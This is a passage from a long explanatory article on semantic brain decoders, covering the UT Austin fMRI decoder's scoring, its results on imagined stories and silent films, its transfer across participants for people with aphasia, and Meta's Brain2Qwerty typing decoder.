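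UT Austin publicised a second example, from another story. The speaker says, "I didn't know whether to scream, cry or run away", and then that she said "Leave me alone!" The decoder produced "Started to scream and cry, and then she just said", followed by the demand to be left alone. This is close, but the speaker only considered screaming, while the woman in the decoded text does it. Scientific American's example is also only partly right. Someone gets up from an air mattress, presses their face to a bedroom window and sees only darkness. The decoded narrator walks up to a window, looks out and sees nothing, but there is no air mattress and the window is open.

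The university's caption says that the example segments were selected by hand to show typical behaviour. They show how the decoder behaves when it is working, but how often it works has to be judged from the scores.

### Scoring a paraphrase

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate. It adds up the word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct a text, then divides by the number of words in the true text. The driver's licence line shows why it fits this decoder badly. The original has seven words and the decoded version has ten, and the only word they share is "yet". Correcting it takes six substitutions and three insertions:

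(6 + 0 + 3) / 7 ≈ 1.29

By this measure, the study's most famous success scores worse than a decoder that printed nothing, which would have seven deletions and a score of 1.00.

In notes on the 2022 version of the study, Matuschak gives the rate over whole stories as 0.92 to 0.94 and calls the measure misleading for a decoder that aims at the gist. That is fair, but the figure still matters because a patient speaking through such a decoder may need to give a name or ask for a particular drug. Antonello and colleagues, from the same laboratory, wrote a year later that accuracy would have to be "excellent" before such a decoder could serve as a speech prosthesis.

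The word error rate also barely distinguishes a decoder that uses the scans from one that doesn't. The direct decoder that Suvakovic and colleagues built got nothing useful from the brain, scoring about 0.96 on whole stories with or without the scans. The Texas decoder's score differed by only a few hundredths, though the comparison is rough because the systems and their tests differ.

The Texas group also used BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, the last of which best fits the decoder's aim of recovering meaning. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word in the decoded and actual texts into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, then measures how closely the words in one text match those in the other. "Purse" and "wallet" therefore count as a near match. But Suvakovic and colleagues' decoder scored 0.77 on whole stories while getting almost none of the words right, so a BERTScore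 is hard to interpret without a baseline.

### What counts as chance

To estimate how well a text could score by chance, the Texas researchers have GPT-1 write stories without any brain scans. These stories use phrases like "i was" and "she said" just as often as the decoded ones. The researchers score each story against the actual one, then see where the decoded text's score falls among these scores.

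Suppose GPT-1 writes 1,000 such texts, and 12 of them score at least as high as the decoded text on some ten-second passage. The estimated probability of doing so well by luck is

p = (12 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.013

The extra 1 in each place counts the decoded text itself, so that p can never be zero.

A ten-minute story contains about 60 such passages. If the decoder were useless, about three of them would still have p below 0.05 by chance. Tang and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate, using a stricter cut-off so that no more than about 5% of the passages they accept should be false alarms.

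This is a tougher baseline than some others. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from MEG signals* (2023), which tried something similar with magnetic recordings, also used text from a language model alone to set the chance level for its sentences. But for an earlier step, the reconstruction of word features, it compared its models with random features, averaged over 500 runs. Random features are easier to beat because they don't resemble language.

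Decoders don't always beat chance. *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings*, the Chinese study, compared its own neural network with a linear model. The network beat chance for everyone, but the linear model did worse than chance for some people on some measures.

The Texas decoder's predictions were much more accurate than chance on several measures, according to NIH. Scientific American reports that the decoder captured meaning better than chance at 72 to 82% of the time points in the stories. Luck can't explain the result over a whole story, since a later test by Antonello and colleagues found a score 16 standard deviations above chance.

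But "better than chance" is a low standard for a single passage. If the speaker describes a drive through town and the decoded text mentions someone in a car, it will probably score better than most stories GPT-1 generates without brain data, even if everything else in it is wrong.

The university made a stronger claim in its press release, saying that about half the time the text "closely (and sometimes precisely)" matched the intended meaning of the original words. It didn't define a close match. The figure is compatible with 72 to 82%, since fewer passages should match closely than beat chance. Judging by *Where There's Smoke*, though, half is believable only if a shared theme counts as close. The decoders did well on the drive past laundromats and dollar stores, which became "small businesses and a grocery store" for S3 and a petrol station "and some stores" for S2. They also did well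 on the parting, when the narrator knows the two women won't be friends and the text for S2 has "i couldn't really be friends with her". Between these moments, the decoded text has little connection to the original for stretches of a minute or more.

A sympathetic reader can also find connections that may not be there. When the two women light their cigarettes and enjoy the nicotine, the text decoded from S3's scan describes a man with a needle, then somebody relaxing in a warm bath. The scan may have contained something about a drug taking effect, but it is just as easy to suppose that GPT-1 happened to generate a hospital scene and the reader supplied the connection. Automatic scores are crude, but they avoid this bias in the decoder's favor.

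Huth also describes an online comprehension test of the decoded text, in which the researchers randomly assigned 100 outside readers to an experimental group and a control group. A researcher who had never seen the decoded text wrote the multiple-choice answers. Someone who knew what the decoder had got right could easily have asked about those things without meaning to.

### Stories told silently

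In the second experiment, the volunteers memorised a story and then narrated it in their heads when instructed, as The Scientist's *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?* describes. The five passages, each about a minute long, came from *Modern Love*, and each volunteer narrated every passage twice. The researchers reused the encoding model they had trained on listening, so the test would work only if silently telling a story produces some of the same brain activity as hearing one.

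The decoder works to some extent on imagined stories. According to NIH, the researchers could tell from the decoded text which of five stories a volunteer was imagining. This is an easy test, because picking one story out of five takes only about 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32). Antonello and colleagues estimate that a single image from a heard story supplies about 11 bits, and a minute of scanning gives 30 images. The test is in effect a return to choosing from a list, so a decoder could get most of the sentences wrong and still pass.

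Tang and colleagues also compared the decoded text with GPT-1's unguided stories, as they had for heard speech. Some passages matched the memorised story better than chance, and some matched transcripts recorded from the volunteers better than chance. The transcripts are a useful check because people change the wording when they recite from memory, so the script may not be quite what the volunteers said to themselves.

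Scientific American reports that the decoder was less accurate here than with heard stories, and the published text supports this. One story is about a man driving around Manhattan with his date, turning right and right again in search of a parking space. For S2 the decoder produced "turn left and right and then down a couple of floors", and for S3 it described the narrator spending some time looking for a place and coming up "empty". In another story a boy tells a frightened girl on a roof that she is the bravest girl he knows. In the decoder's version for S2, someone hugs the narrator and whispers "you saved me". Those were better matches than the output for a story about a Himalayan temple, with monks, dogs and offerings of fruit, which included police officers, a car journey and a piece of cake.

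The results give only limited support to the idea that the decoder turns thoughts into sentences. UT Austin's release says that a participant listening to the line about the driver's licence "had their thoughts translated", but the line was Hixson's, and the volunteer heard it on a recording. Most of the study's evidence, including every publicised sentence above, also comes from words the volunteers heard. Antonello and colleagues say the 2023 study showed that the words a person is "hearing or thinking" can be predicted from fMRI. The "thinking" was the volunteers' recitation, on cue, of five memorised passages.

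The experiment used rehearsed stories because researchers need to know the right answer to score a decoder, and nobody can supply a transcript of a daydream. Asking people afterwards what they were thinking would add errors of memory to those of the decoder. But a rehearsed story is unusually orderly. It has full sentences, it moves at about the speed of speech, and the person is concentrating on it. Worries, half-formed plans and stray memories may have none of these features, and the experiment didn't test whether the decoder could decode them.

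A third experiment suggests that the decoder picks up more than the sound reaching the ear. The researchers played two stories at once and asked the volunteer to listen to one of them. According to Nature Asia, the decoder could identify the meaning of the story the person was following. Both stories played through the headphones, so the difference must come from how the brain processed them. The decoder therefore tracks what a person is paying attention to, at least when that is a story.

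### Four films without sound

The researchers then showed the volunteers four short animated films with no language or sound, and again used the decoders they had trained on speech.

A silent film has no words to compare with the decoder's output, so the researchers scored the output against descriptions written for visually impaired audiences, Freeman reports. In one of the films, Pixar's *La Luna*, a boy, his father and his grandfather row out to sea, climb a ladder to the moon and sweep up fallen stars. When a shooting star crashes onto the moon in front of the boy, the text decoded from S2's scans reads "i hear a crash and see a cloud of dust". When the boy clings to the top of the ladder, the text describes a man standing on a fence "a little higher than a person should be".

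Most of the decoded text for this film is much less accurate. *La Luna* is a gentle film, yet the decoded versions contain knives, blood, a suicide and several trips to hospital. They also frequently mention girlfriends, parents and lost phones. All this seems to come from GPT-1, which was trained on a great deal of Reddit text and tends to predict first-person accounts of misfortune. Even the good lines are in the first person, although the film has no narrator.

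UT Austin says the decoder could accurately describe "certain events" from the films, which is about right if "certain" means "a few". Scientific American notes that the decoder was less accurate on the film than on stories people heard.

Huth told reporters that the film results surprised him more than those for imagined speech, and added, "I think we are decoding something that is deeper than language". The earlier maps of meaning fit this idea, since they held for reading as well as listening. If the same brain tissue responds to a crash whether a person hears about it or sees it, an encoding model fitted to stories should partly work for films. Another possibility is that the volunteers described the films to themselves in words as they watched, a habit they may have formed over many hours of listening to stories in the scanner. The decoded text alone isn't enough to tell which explanation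 is right, and both may be partly true.

### Decoding from one region at a time

The whole-brain decoder uses 10,000 voxels, so its performance doesn't show where the useful ones are. Tang and colleagues repeated the decoding with signals from one region at a time, using three regions known to be active in language processing. These included the association cortex where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet, towards the back of the brain, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

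If each brain region represents different information, such as people in one and places in another, the decoder should recover only fragments of the text from any single region, and those fragments should differ between regions. If the regions hold overlapping information, the decoder should recover much of the same text from any one of them.

NIH reports that, by most measures, the decoder did much better than chance using data from any one of the three brain regions. The association region or the prefrontal region alone was enough to reproduce most of the word sequences decoded from the whole brain. NIH says this suggests that each region separately represents individual words and phrases.

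The experiment shows that information about a phrase's meaning is present in several brain regions, but it doesn't show that each region worked it out independently, or that the brain would manage without one of them. The regions are in constant contact, and the blood signal that fMRI measures combines several seconds of activity. If one region worked out the meaning of a phrase and passed it to another within half a second, fMRI would show the information in both. When a decoder recovers a phrase from a region, it has found activity that goes along with the phrase's meaning, not a stored copy of the phrase.

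The duplication could make the decoder useful to people who have lost some of their language regions to a stroke, as many of its intended users have. These results give some hope that the remaining regions would be enough, but the scans came from healthy brains, and damage to one region may change how the others respond.

### How much of this is the language model?

An obvious objection to all these results is that GPT-1 writes good English by itself. A reader may credit the scanner for an entire coherent paragraph about a crying woman, but the grammar, the linking phrases and much of the detail came from GPT-1, which can predict how such stories go. d’Ascoli and colleagues likewise wrote that the Texas study used fMRI "to guide a language model during its text generation process".

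The objection is correct about fluency. Nothing in the study shows that the grammar of the decoded sentences comes from the brain, and the confusion over who is driving whom suggests that much of it doesn't.

The objection that the output comes from the language model is weaker for content, because the chance level already includes that model. Text that GPT-1 writes alone is just as fluent but matches the actual story less well. The only difference between the two is the scan, so the extra match must come from it. The five imagined stories provide a second check. The same language model produced the text for all of them, so its tendencies can't explain how the researchers told them apart.

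The three volunteers' scans had only the story in common, but their decoders shared a language model, so either could make their texts agree. If all three texts mention somebody's mother, that is poor evidence that the detail came from the scans, because mothers turn up constantly, even in the text for *La Luna*. All three mentioning driving within the same ten seconds is much better evidence. Four minutes into the story, the two women compare where they went to college, and all three texts mention a college or university. The friend's plan to become a vet then becomes a career in teaching, engineering or physics. The scans seem to have supplied the general subject of education and work, while the language model filled in a profession.

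These controls measure averages, so they can't show which words in a particular sentence reflect the scan. A reader who has only the decoded text, as a doctor or a police officer would, can't know that "college" reflects the scan and "physics" doesn't, because the decoder presents both words the same way. The decoder would be more useful and safer if it marked the words for which the scan made a real difference.

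Outside scientists mostly welcomed the results without overselling them. Anna Ivanova, a neuroscientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that there was "definitely a long way to go" but that the results were better than any earlier fMRI language decoding. Martin Schrimpf, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said they "just look really good" and credited a much more accurate model of the language system. The better model may be only part of the explanation, because extra training of GPT-1 on similar stories helped a lot in later tests.

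Rainer Goebel of Maastricht University said through the Science Media Centre that implanted electrodes are still better in principle, because they can record the firing of single neurons or nearby electric fields. None of the three disputed that the decoder had extracted meaning from the scans.

### Three members of one laboratory

Three volunteers is a small number, and they were already familiar with the project. According to Huth's reporting form, the group recruited its fMRI participants from the laboratory and used those who volunteered for at least six sessions. Seven people took part across all the experiments, all of them healthy native English speakers aged 23 to 36. The group did not calculate beforehand how many people it would need.

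On the form, the researchers justify using only three volunteers by the large amount of data they collected from each. They fitted and tested a separate decoder for each volunteer, and they describe the outcome as three independent replications. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. In a drug trial, each patient contributes a few measurements and the result is an average over the group, so three patients would be far too few. Here each volunteer contributed thousands of images, and the researchers could test whether the decoder beat chance for each person separately. Even if it worked for only one of them, that would show such decoding is possible.

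Jalouzot and colleagues have since found that decoding improves more with extra hours of data from the same people than with data from extra people. They limit this conclusion to datasets like theirs, which had 13.5 hours from each of only eight participants.

Tang and colleagues saw diminishing returns as they added training sessions. Their larger training sets had included all the data in the smaller ones, so they checked whether this overlap was the cause. They simulated brain responses to 36 sessions of stories, then trained decoders on 3, 7, 11 or 15 sessions, with and without overlap between the sets. The performance curves were very similar, so the overlap doesn't explain the diminishing returns.

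Researchers who adjust a program after seeing the results may end up fitting it to the test. To reduce this risk, the Texas researchers did all their exploring on S3's responses to one test story, then froze the procedure before they looked at the other volunteers, stories and experiments. The results for S1 and S2 are therefore somewhat stronger evidence than those for S3, which include the line about the driver's licence.

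Three people are too few to show how many others the method would work for. If it works for a fraction f of the population, the probability that it works for three people picked at random is f³. This is about 0.05 when f is 0.37, so three successes out of three can't comfortably rule out that the method fails for most people. These three were also not picked at random. They were used to the scanner, could lie still for hours and presumably wanted the experiment to succeed.

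Huth argues in his form that this shouldn't affect the results, because the volunteers were doing natural tasks such as listening to stories. That seems reasonable for heard speech, since it is hard to see how enthusiasm alone could produce patterns of blood flow that decode into the right story. But enthusiasm may well have helped the volunteers keep their heads still and pay attention, and both would give a cleaner signal. The argument is less convincing for the silent stories. Memorising a passage and reciting it in one's head at a steady pace, inside a noisy machine, takes discipline, and members of a language laboratory are likely to be better at it than most people.

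Later papers have studied fewer new people than their number suggests, because the Texas group released most of its recordings and other researchers use them as a standard test. Yin and colleagues, for example, used these recordings to compare their method with the Texas decoder, BrainLLM and MapGuide. A better score on this test shows that a method extracts more from those particular brains. The Chinese study is more helpful for judging whether decoding works in other people, since it used different volunteers and a different language and still beat chance for each volunteer, although with another kind of decoder. None of this work shows how the Texas decoder would perform for someone who has lost the ability to speak, and such a person may not be able to spend 16 hours in a scanner.

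## The 2025 version: about an hour of scanning for a new person

Many of the people who might benefit from a language decoder could not have trained the 2023 one because they have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Someone with aphasia may know what they want to say but be unable to find the words, and many also have trouble understanding speech. UT Austin's *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* puts the number affected in the United States at about a million, while *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* (Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues, 2026) puts it at more than 2.4 million.

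Training the 2023 decoder for one person required scanning their brain while they listened to 16 hours of spoken stories. A person who can't follow the stories won't show the usual brain responses to their meaning, so more scanning wouldn't help. In Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts*, Huth said that in such cases "we might not be able to build models for their brain at all".

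Huth and Tang therefore tried to transfer a decoder from one person's brain to another's. Their paper came out in *Current Biology* on 6 February 2025. They had already presented a shorter version, *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024), at a conference. In that version, a decoder transferred with 70 minutes of scanning scored a little over half as high as one trained on ten hours of the person's own data, even when the person had spent those 70 minutes watching films without words.

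### Matching two brains by their responses

A decoder trained on one person can't be used directly on another. Its encoding model has separate weights for each of thousands of voxels, and a voxel in the same position in someone else's brain may respond to different things. People have much the same specialised regions, but the exact arrangement varies.

Functional alignment gets around this by matching two people's brains by how they respond to the same stories or films. If activity in a patch of one person's cortex rises and falls in step with activity in a patch of another's throughout a film, the two patches probably respond to similar content, even if they are in different places.

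Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues had already used responses to a film to build encoding models of meaning that worked across people, in *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* (2018). Tang and Huth took their converter method from research on decoding images, including a 2015 paper co-written by Yukiyasu Kamitani. But the earlier studies had aligned brains using the same kind of material that they trained the decoder on. Tang and Huth wanted to know whether films could align two brains well enough to transfer a decoder trained on stories.

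They started by training decoders in the usual way on reference participants, people who had each listened to ten hours of stories. The reference participants and the new person, whom Tang and Huth call the goal participant, then took in the same smaller set of stories or films. From these shared recordings, the converter learned to predict each voxel in a reference brain from many voxels in the new person's brain:

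r̂(t) = c₁g₁(t) + c₂g₂(t) + … + cₙgₙ(t)

Here r̂(t) is the predicted signal in one reference voxel at time t, each g is the signal in one of the new person's voxels at the same moment, and each c is a weight.

In an invented example, two of the new person's voxels, A and B, read 1 and 0 at one moment in a film, 0 and 1 at a second, and 2 and 1 at a third. The reference voxel reads 0.8, 0.3 and 1.9 at the same moments. Weights of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B reproduce all three reference readings; at the third moment, for example, 0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.9. Later, the new person hears a story, and at one moment A reads 0.5 and B reads 2. The converter predicts that the reference voxel would have read 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0.

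Once the converter has done this for every reference voxel, the results together estimate how the reference participant's brain would have responded to the new person's story. The reference participant's decoder can then search for text that matches this estimate, just as it would with a real scan of the reference participant. Tang and Huth combined the predictions of two reference decoders to reduce the effect of one reference brain's quirks.

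Fitting the converter does not use words. The link between brain activity and words comes entirely from the reference participants' ten hours of stories, so the new person's scans only need to show how their brain activity corresponds to that of the reference participants.

The real fit is much harder than the example because 70 minutes of scanning, at one image every two seconds, gives only 2,100 images. If each prediction uses thousands of voxels, there are more weights to fit than images. In later work, Tang and Huth fitted their converters with ridge regression, the same penalised method they use for encoding models.

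### The scores

The conference version had three participants, and each took a turn as the new person while the other two served as references. The researchers had up to 320 minutes of stories and 70 minutes of silent films for alignment. They tested the decoders on a story that they had not used for alignment or training, which each person heard once. The scores are BERTScores, averaged over the whole story and expressed in standard deviations above chance:

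| Scans from the person being decoded | Whose decoder | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes of silent films | The other two participants' | 8.3 |
| 70 minutes of stories | The other two participants' | 9.2 |
| 10 hours of stories | Their own | 15.3 |

The films therefore gave 54% of the score obtained with ten hours of the person's own data, and the stories gave 60%. These results are surprisingly close, since the test was a spoken story.

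For a patient who can only manage an hour of scanning, though, the alternative to a decoder adapted from other people is one trained on that hour alone. Tang and Huth compared the two approaches with as little as 8 minutes of data and as much as 128 minutes of stories or 64 minutes of films. The adapted decoders did better than those trained only on the person's own recordings. Training a decoder only on a person's responses to silent films required words to match the scenes, so the researchers transcribed the films' audio descriptions.

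UT Austin described the result as "similar decoding at a fraction of the time", and Live Science wrote that decoders were only slightly more accurate for the people they were trained on. The conference scores suggest a larger drop in accuracy. Tang and Huth wrote that the transferred decoders recovered the meaning less precisely and less consistently.

In one example, the speaker in the test story says she is a waitress in an ice cream parlour and doesn't know where she wants to be, but knows "it's not that". The film-based version of the decoder produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by something about having to take orders, disliking them and working on them every day. The dull job and the orders are right, or at least a fair guess at what a waitress does. The decoder left out the ice cream and the point of her remark, which was her uncertainty about the future.

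The "new person" in these tests was new to the decoder but not to brain scanning. All three participants had ten hours of story recordings, which the researchers needed to calculate the 15.3. They set most of that data aside to imitate someone with an hour of scanning. This is a reasonable way to test the mathematics, but an hour of scans from a first-time patient might well be noisier than an hour from such practised volunteers.

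### Why a silent film is enough

The converter can learn from films because some of the same voxels respond to similar content in films and stories. Suppose a region in the reference brain responds to people in danger, whether the danger is seen or heard about. A chase in a film will raise the signal there, and the converter will find the new person's voxels whose signal rises at the same point in the film. When the new person later hears a story about a chase, those voxels should respond again, and the converter will map their signal to the matching region in the reference brain.

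This depends on the film covering a wide enough range of subjects, because the converter can't learn how two brains correspond for content that never comes up. A Pixar short presumably includes many chases but little about subjects such as mortgages.

Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, show more closely what carries over. They transferred encoding models this time, to map where a person's brain represents different meanings, and they used four healthy participants aged 22 to 38. The converter ran in the opposite direction, from the reference brains to the new person's:

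β_new = β_ref × γ

β_ref is the table of weights that predicts the reference participants' voxels from word features, γ is the converter, and multiplying them gives weights that predict the new person's voxels from words.

For comparison, the researchers trained another model on five hours of the person's own story data. They used both models to predict each voxel's response to 10,470 words, then compared the two models' top 20 words for each voxel. When stories were used for alignment, the overlap could exceed 10%, compared with 0.19% by chance. That is only about two words in twenty, but the test is strict because only exact matches count. If one list has "nurse" and the other has "doctor", they don't count as a match.

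Twenty minutes of silent film was enough to reproduce many details of the story-based map. The two maps differed mainly in the visual and auditory cortex, where responses to a film and a spoken story should differ. A model trained only on the new person's scans from those 20 minutes sometimes separated concrete from abstract concepts but did not reliably capture finer distinctions.

With stories, the model transferred from other people still beat one trained on more than three hours of the person's own data, although its advantage shrank as the amount of that data grew. With films, the advantage didn't shrink. Tang and Huth suggest that this is because the person's own model has to learn from verbal descriptions, which leave out much of what is on the screen. Adding more reference participants also improved the maps, but much of the gain came from the second one.

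Even a shared film may not always be necessary. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* describes a converter for the visual cortex that can align brain activity from people who have not seen the same images. It hasn't been shown to work for a language decoder. The 2025 method still needs the new person's cooperation, but consent is complicated because someone who agrees to watch cartoons in a scanner may not realise that the recording could help decode language.

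### Is the decoded information "above" language?

Huth concludes from the success with films that what the decoder picks up doesn't depend on how the information arrived. He told the university that it picks up representations of "something above the level of language", not language itself. Kamitani, who was not involved in the study, similarly told Live Science that some representation of meaning "does not care from which modality it comes".

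As with the 2023 film results, people may be silently describing the films to themselves. They may also picture a story as they listen. Either habit would make brain recordings from films and stories look alike, even without a code independent of both words and images. A reviewer of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI*, a study by Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues in Toulouse, raised the same objection, arguing that decoding across vision and language does not necessarily imply abstraction.

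The Toulouse experiment also suggests that the overlap is partial. Six people looked at thousands of photographs and short captions in the scanner. Decoders trained on captions chose the right photograph over a wrong one 73% of the time, and decoders trained on photographs chose the right caption 68% of the time, with chance at 50%. The published averages imply that the photograph-trained decoders scored about 88% on photographs, so much of what they had learned was specific to seeing. The participants also had to say whether a caption matched the photograph before it, which gave them more reason to translate between words and pictures than people watching a Pixar film have.

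Silent narration could explain the Texas result only if people narrated the film in fairly similar ways, because the converter matches two brains moment by moment. Two people describing the same film in their heads would choose different words and start at different times, which counts against the narration theory. It doesn't rule the theory out, because they would probably describe the same event within a few seconds of each other, and the blood signal blurs several seconds together anyway.

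Researchers also disagree about how the brain represents concepts. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) notes that there are no clearly defined regions for them. One theory, which Nikolaus and colleagues summarise, is that the brain has "convergence zones" that link the senses. Seeing a dog first activates the visual cortex, and the convergence zones then activate related areas, including the language network. If that is right, a silent film normally activates language areas, and the decoder may be using language after all. A rival theory places a single hub for meaning in the anterior temporal lobes, towards the front of the brain's sides. The Texas decoder could work under either theory.

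Recordings from inside the skull give some support to the linguistic interpretation. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding lexical semantic information in temporoparietal cortices*, recorded brain activity from 12 epilepsy patients as they named pictures. They could decode the picture's category before the patient spoke, and the activity fitted numbers from language models better than those from vision models. They took this to mean that the signals were specifically linguistic. This is weaker evidence about watching films, however, because naming a picture requires finding a word. Numbers derived from text also describe what things are and do, so a good fit doesn't show that the brain was using words.

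Huth's claim seems too strong as he states it. The transfer shows that the patterns produced by films and stories correspond well enough for a decoder to use. It doesn't show whether those patterns are independent of language, which is hard to test in healthy people with fluent inner speech.

### People with aphasia

According to UT Austin, the researchers in the 2025 study simulated a stroke by running analyses that mimicked the patterns of brain damage found in people with aphasia, and the decoder could still turn the healthy participants' scans into text about the story. This fits the 2023 finding that several regions carry overlapping information. But the analyses tested only how the decoder handles missing data. A real stroke can also change how the surviving tissue responds, and years of recovery may change it further.

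The converter makes no assumptions about anatomy, so if a stroke has destroyed the region that would normally match a reference voxel, it can use whichever surviving voxels best predict that voxel. It will fail only if none of them carry the information. Silent films also have a scientific advantage over stories. Tang and Huth warn that new participants need to understand the material as well as the reference participants did, or a difference in comprehension could look like a difference in brain organisation.

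Maya Henry, an aphasia researcher at the university, joined the project for the next stage. She told The Daily Texan that the researchers planned to recruit people with aphasia for decoding experiments and ask for their ideas about the technology (*UT researchers develop AI brain decoder with promising uses for aphasia patients*, 2025).

The first results came in September 2025, in *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke* (Tang, Millanski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scanned two people with aphasia and three healthy controls. One patient had mild to moderate aphasia that mainly affected speaking. The other had severe difficulty with both speaking and understanding, and a motor speech impairment. Everyone watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories, and the researchers used both to align the brains. They then applied decoders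 from the healthy controls to the patients' responses to new films and stories, and report that the decoders recovered the gist. In the undamaged parts of the cortex, the patients' maps of meaning were consistent with the controls'.

The second patient matters for the dispute over language because a person who has great difficulty producing and understanding words seems less likely to narrate a silent film fluently in their head. If the decoder's output still matches the film, narration is probably not the whole explanation. But this is only one person, and someone with severe speech difficulties may still have inner speech. Because these results come from four hours of scanning, they also don't yet show that an hour of film alone is enough for a patient.

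In April 2026, Tang, Huth, Henry and others followed this with a preprint, *Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke*, on people with different kinds of aphasia. The decoders produced continuous text that could describe what participants were hearing about, seeing or imagining. When no language was involved, participants with aphasia and healthy participants processed similar amounts of information, and their brains responded to concepts in largely the same places. The researchers conclude that aphasia can leave concepts largely intact, which fits many patients' reports that they know what they mean but can't say it.

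A team led from Pittsburgh reached a similar conclusion by a different method, although one of its members, Stephen Wilson, also worked on the Texas project. Swiderski and colleagues scanned eight healthy controls and six people who had had aphasia for 7.5 to 12.5 years. The participants saw 57 pictures, such as a carrot or a harp, and thought of features of each one. The researchers removed the effects of visual similarity as far as they could, then tested whether they could tell from brain activity which of two pictures was which.

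The average accuracy was 71.0% for the people with aphasia and 69.4% for the controls, where guessing would give 50%. Three of the controls scored close to chance and pulled their group's average down, so the similar averages don't show that a stroke makes no difference. Across all 14 participants, accuracy was strongly correlated with scan reliability (rank correlation 0.84), so the comparison may depend as much on whose scans were reliable as on who had aphasia. Accuracy was not significantly related to the size of the damage or the severity of the aphasia, but only a very strong relationship would have been detectable with six people, none of whom had severe aphasia.

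Swiderski and colleagues also tested which description of meaning best fitted the brain activity. Ratings of how people experience things, such as how they look, move or feel, fitted better than numbers based on which words occur together. This is some evidence against the linguistic interpretation that Lee and colleagues favour, though asking people to think of an object's features may have given the ratings an advantage. In the aphasia group, the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several models.

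All these pictures, films and stories came from the experimenter. In conversation, a patient would have to understand a question and think of an answer, and the decoder would have to pick out the answer. Anderson, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Neural Decoding of the Semantics of Silently Imagined Answers*. Their participants memorised facts about fictional characters, such as Mary, a policewoman who paints and keeps a chameleon, and later silently answered questions about them in the scanner.

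In 13 healthy people, the researchers could detect the meaning of the imagined answer separately from that of the question. In four people whose strokes had damaged their ability to retrieve the sounds of words, the evidence was tentative, and the answers appeared later and in different parts of the network than in the healthy people. A decoder built from healthy people's data reflects their timing, so it may look for a patient's answer too early.

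## Other ways of getting text from the brain, 2025 to 2026

The Texas laboratory still uses fMRI to recover the gist of what a person hears. Most other groups use faster recording methods and try to recover the exact words. In the best-known of these projects, Meta's Brain2Qwerty, volunteers type rather than listen to or imagine stories.

### Typing without an implant

Meta's researchers recorded their volunteers at the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language in Spain. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1, for which 35 healthy people, all skilled typists, typed Spanish sentences during MEG or EEG recording. Each sentence appeared on a screen one word at a time. After a 1.5-second pause, the volunteer typed it from memory. The screen didn't show the typed letters, because eyes that follow a line of text leave traces in the recording. It showed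 only a small square that turned ten degrees at each keystroke. Each session produced a little under an hour of data.

The decoder's first network uses the half-second of signal around each keystroke to estimate which of 29 classes of key the person was aiming for. A second network revises these estimates using the whole sentence. Then a simple language model, which has learned common letter sequences from the Spanish Wikipedia, adds a weighted score.

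The researchers report the character error rate, which is calculated like the word error rate but counts letters. In the version published in *Nature Neuroscience*, the average was 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. In the preprint, the averages were 32% and 67%. Its MEG error rates ranged from 19% for the best volunteer to 45% for the worst, and the EEG output rarely made sense.

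Most of the useful signal seems to come from finger movements. The decoder's wrong letters tended to be close to the correct ones on the keyboard, which would not be expected if it were picking up the meaning of the sentence. The researchers also had a program sort the first network's internal representations of the keys into two groups. With no information about hands, it completely separated the left-hand keys from the right-hand keys.

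The typing errors are harder to interpret. One volunteer, asked to type "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" (the benefit outweighs the risks), typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the decoder produced the correct sentence. Ten of the eleven right-hand letters in that sentence are exactly one key too far to the left, so the volunteer had probably misplaced that hand and then made nearly all the right movements. A decoder of finger movements could get such a sentence right with little help from a language model, though Lévy and colleagues credit the language model with such corrections. Over the whole dataset, the decoder without its language model got 65% of mistyped letters wrong, compared with 38% of correctly typed ones, which also suggests that it relies on finger movements.

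Version 2 followed in June 2026 and no longer needs to know when each key was pressed. Nine volunteers each spent ten hours in the MEG machine, where they listened to sentences, pausing after each one before typing it. Together they typed about 22,000 sentences. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) gives an average word accuracy of 61%, and 78% for the best volunteer. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same average as a word error rate of 39%. Accuracy was still rising with more data.

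The researchers also tested how much the language model contributes. The word error rate was 55% from the brain signal alone. A simple model of letter sequences, like the one in version 1, reduced it to 43%, and a large language model trained further on the brain data reduced it to 39%. However, the large model slightly increased the share of wrong letters, from 28% with the brain signal alone to 31%. When the signal is weak, the large model produces a fluent sentence that doesn't match what was typed. For example, when the worst-performing volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the decoder produced "had she not fallen down the stairs".

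Brain2Qwerty mainly decodes finger movements and uses knowledge of language to correct the result. It could still be very useful, but it learns from typing, which its intended users can't do (The Next Web, 2026). Lévy and colleagues suggest having patients imagine typing, or building a decoder that is trained on healthy people but also works for others. Meta says version 2 can decode in real time, but The Decoder reports that it can't yet.

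### A shortcut through word length

Decoding words that people hear, rather than type, has proved much harder than it looked in 2025. The leading method for MEG and EEG came from d'Ascoli and colleagues, and several later decoders and benchmarks adopted it. In September 2026, Jayalath and Parker Jones, who had built on the method themselves, found that they could reproduce most of its advantage without any brain data (*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*).

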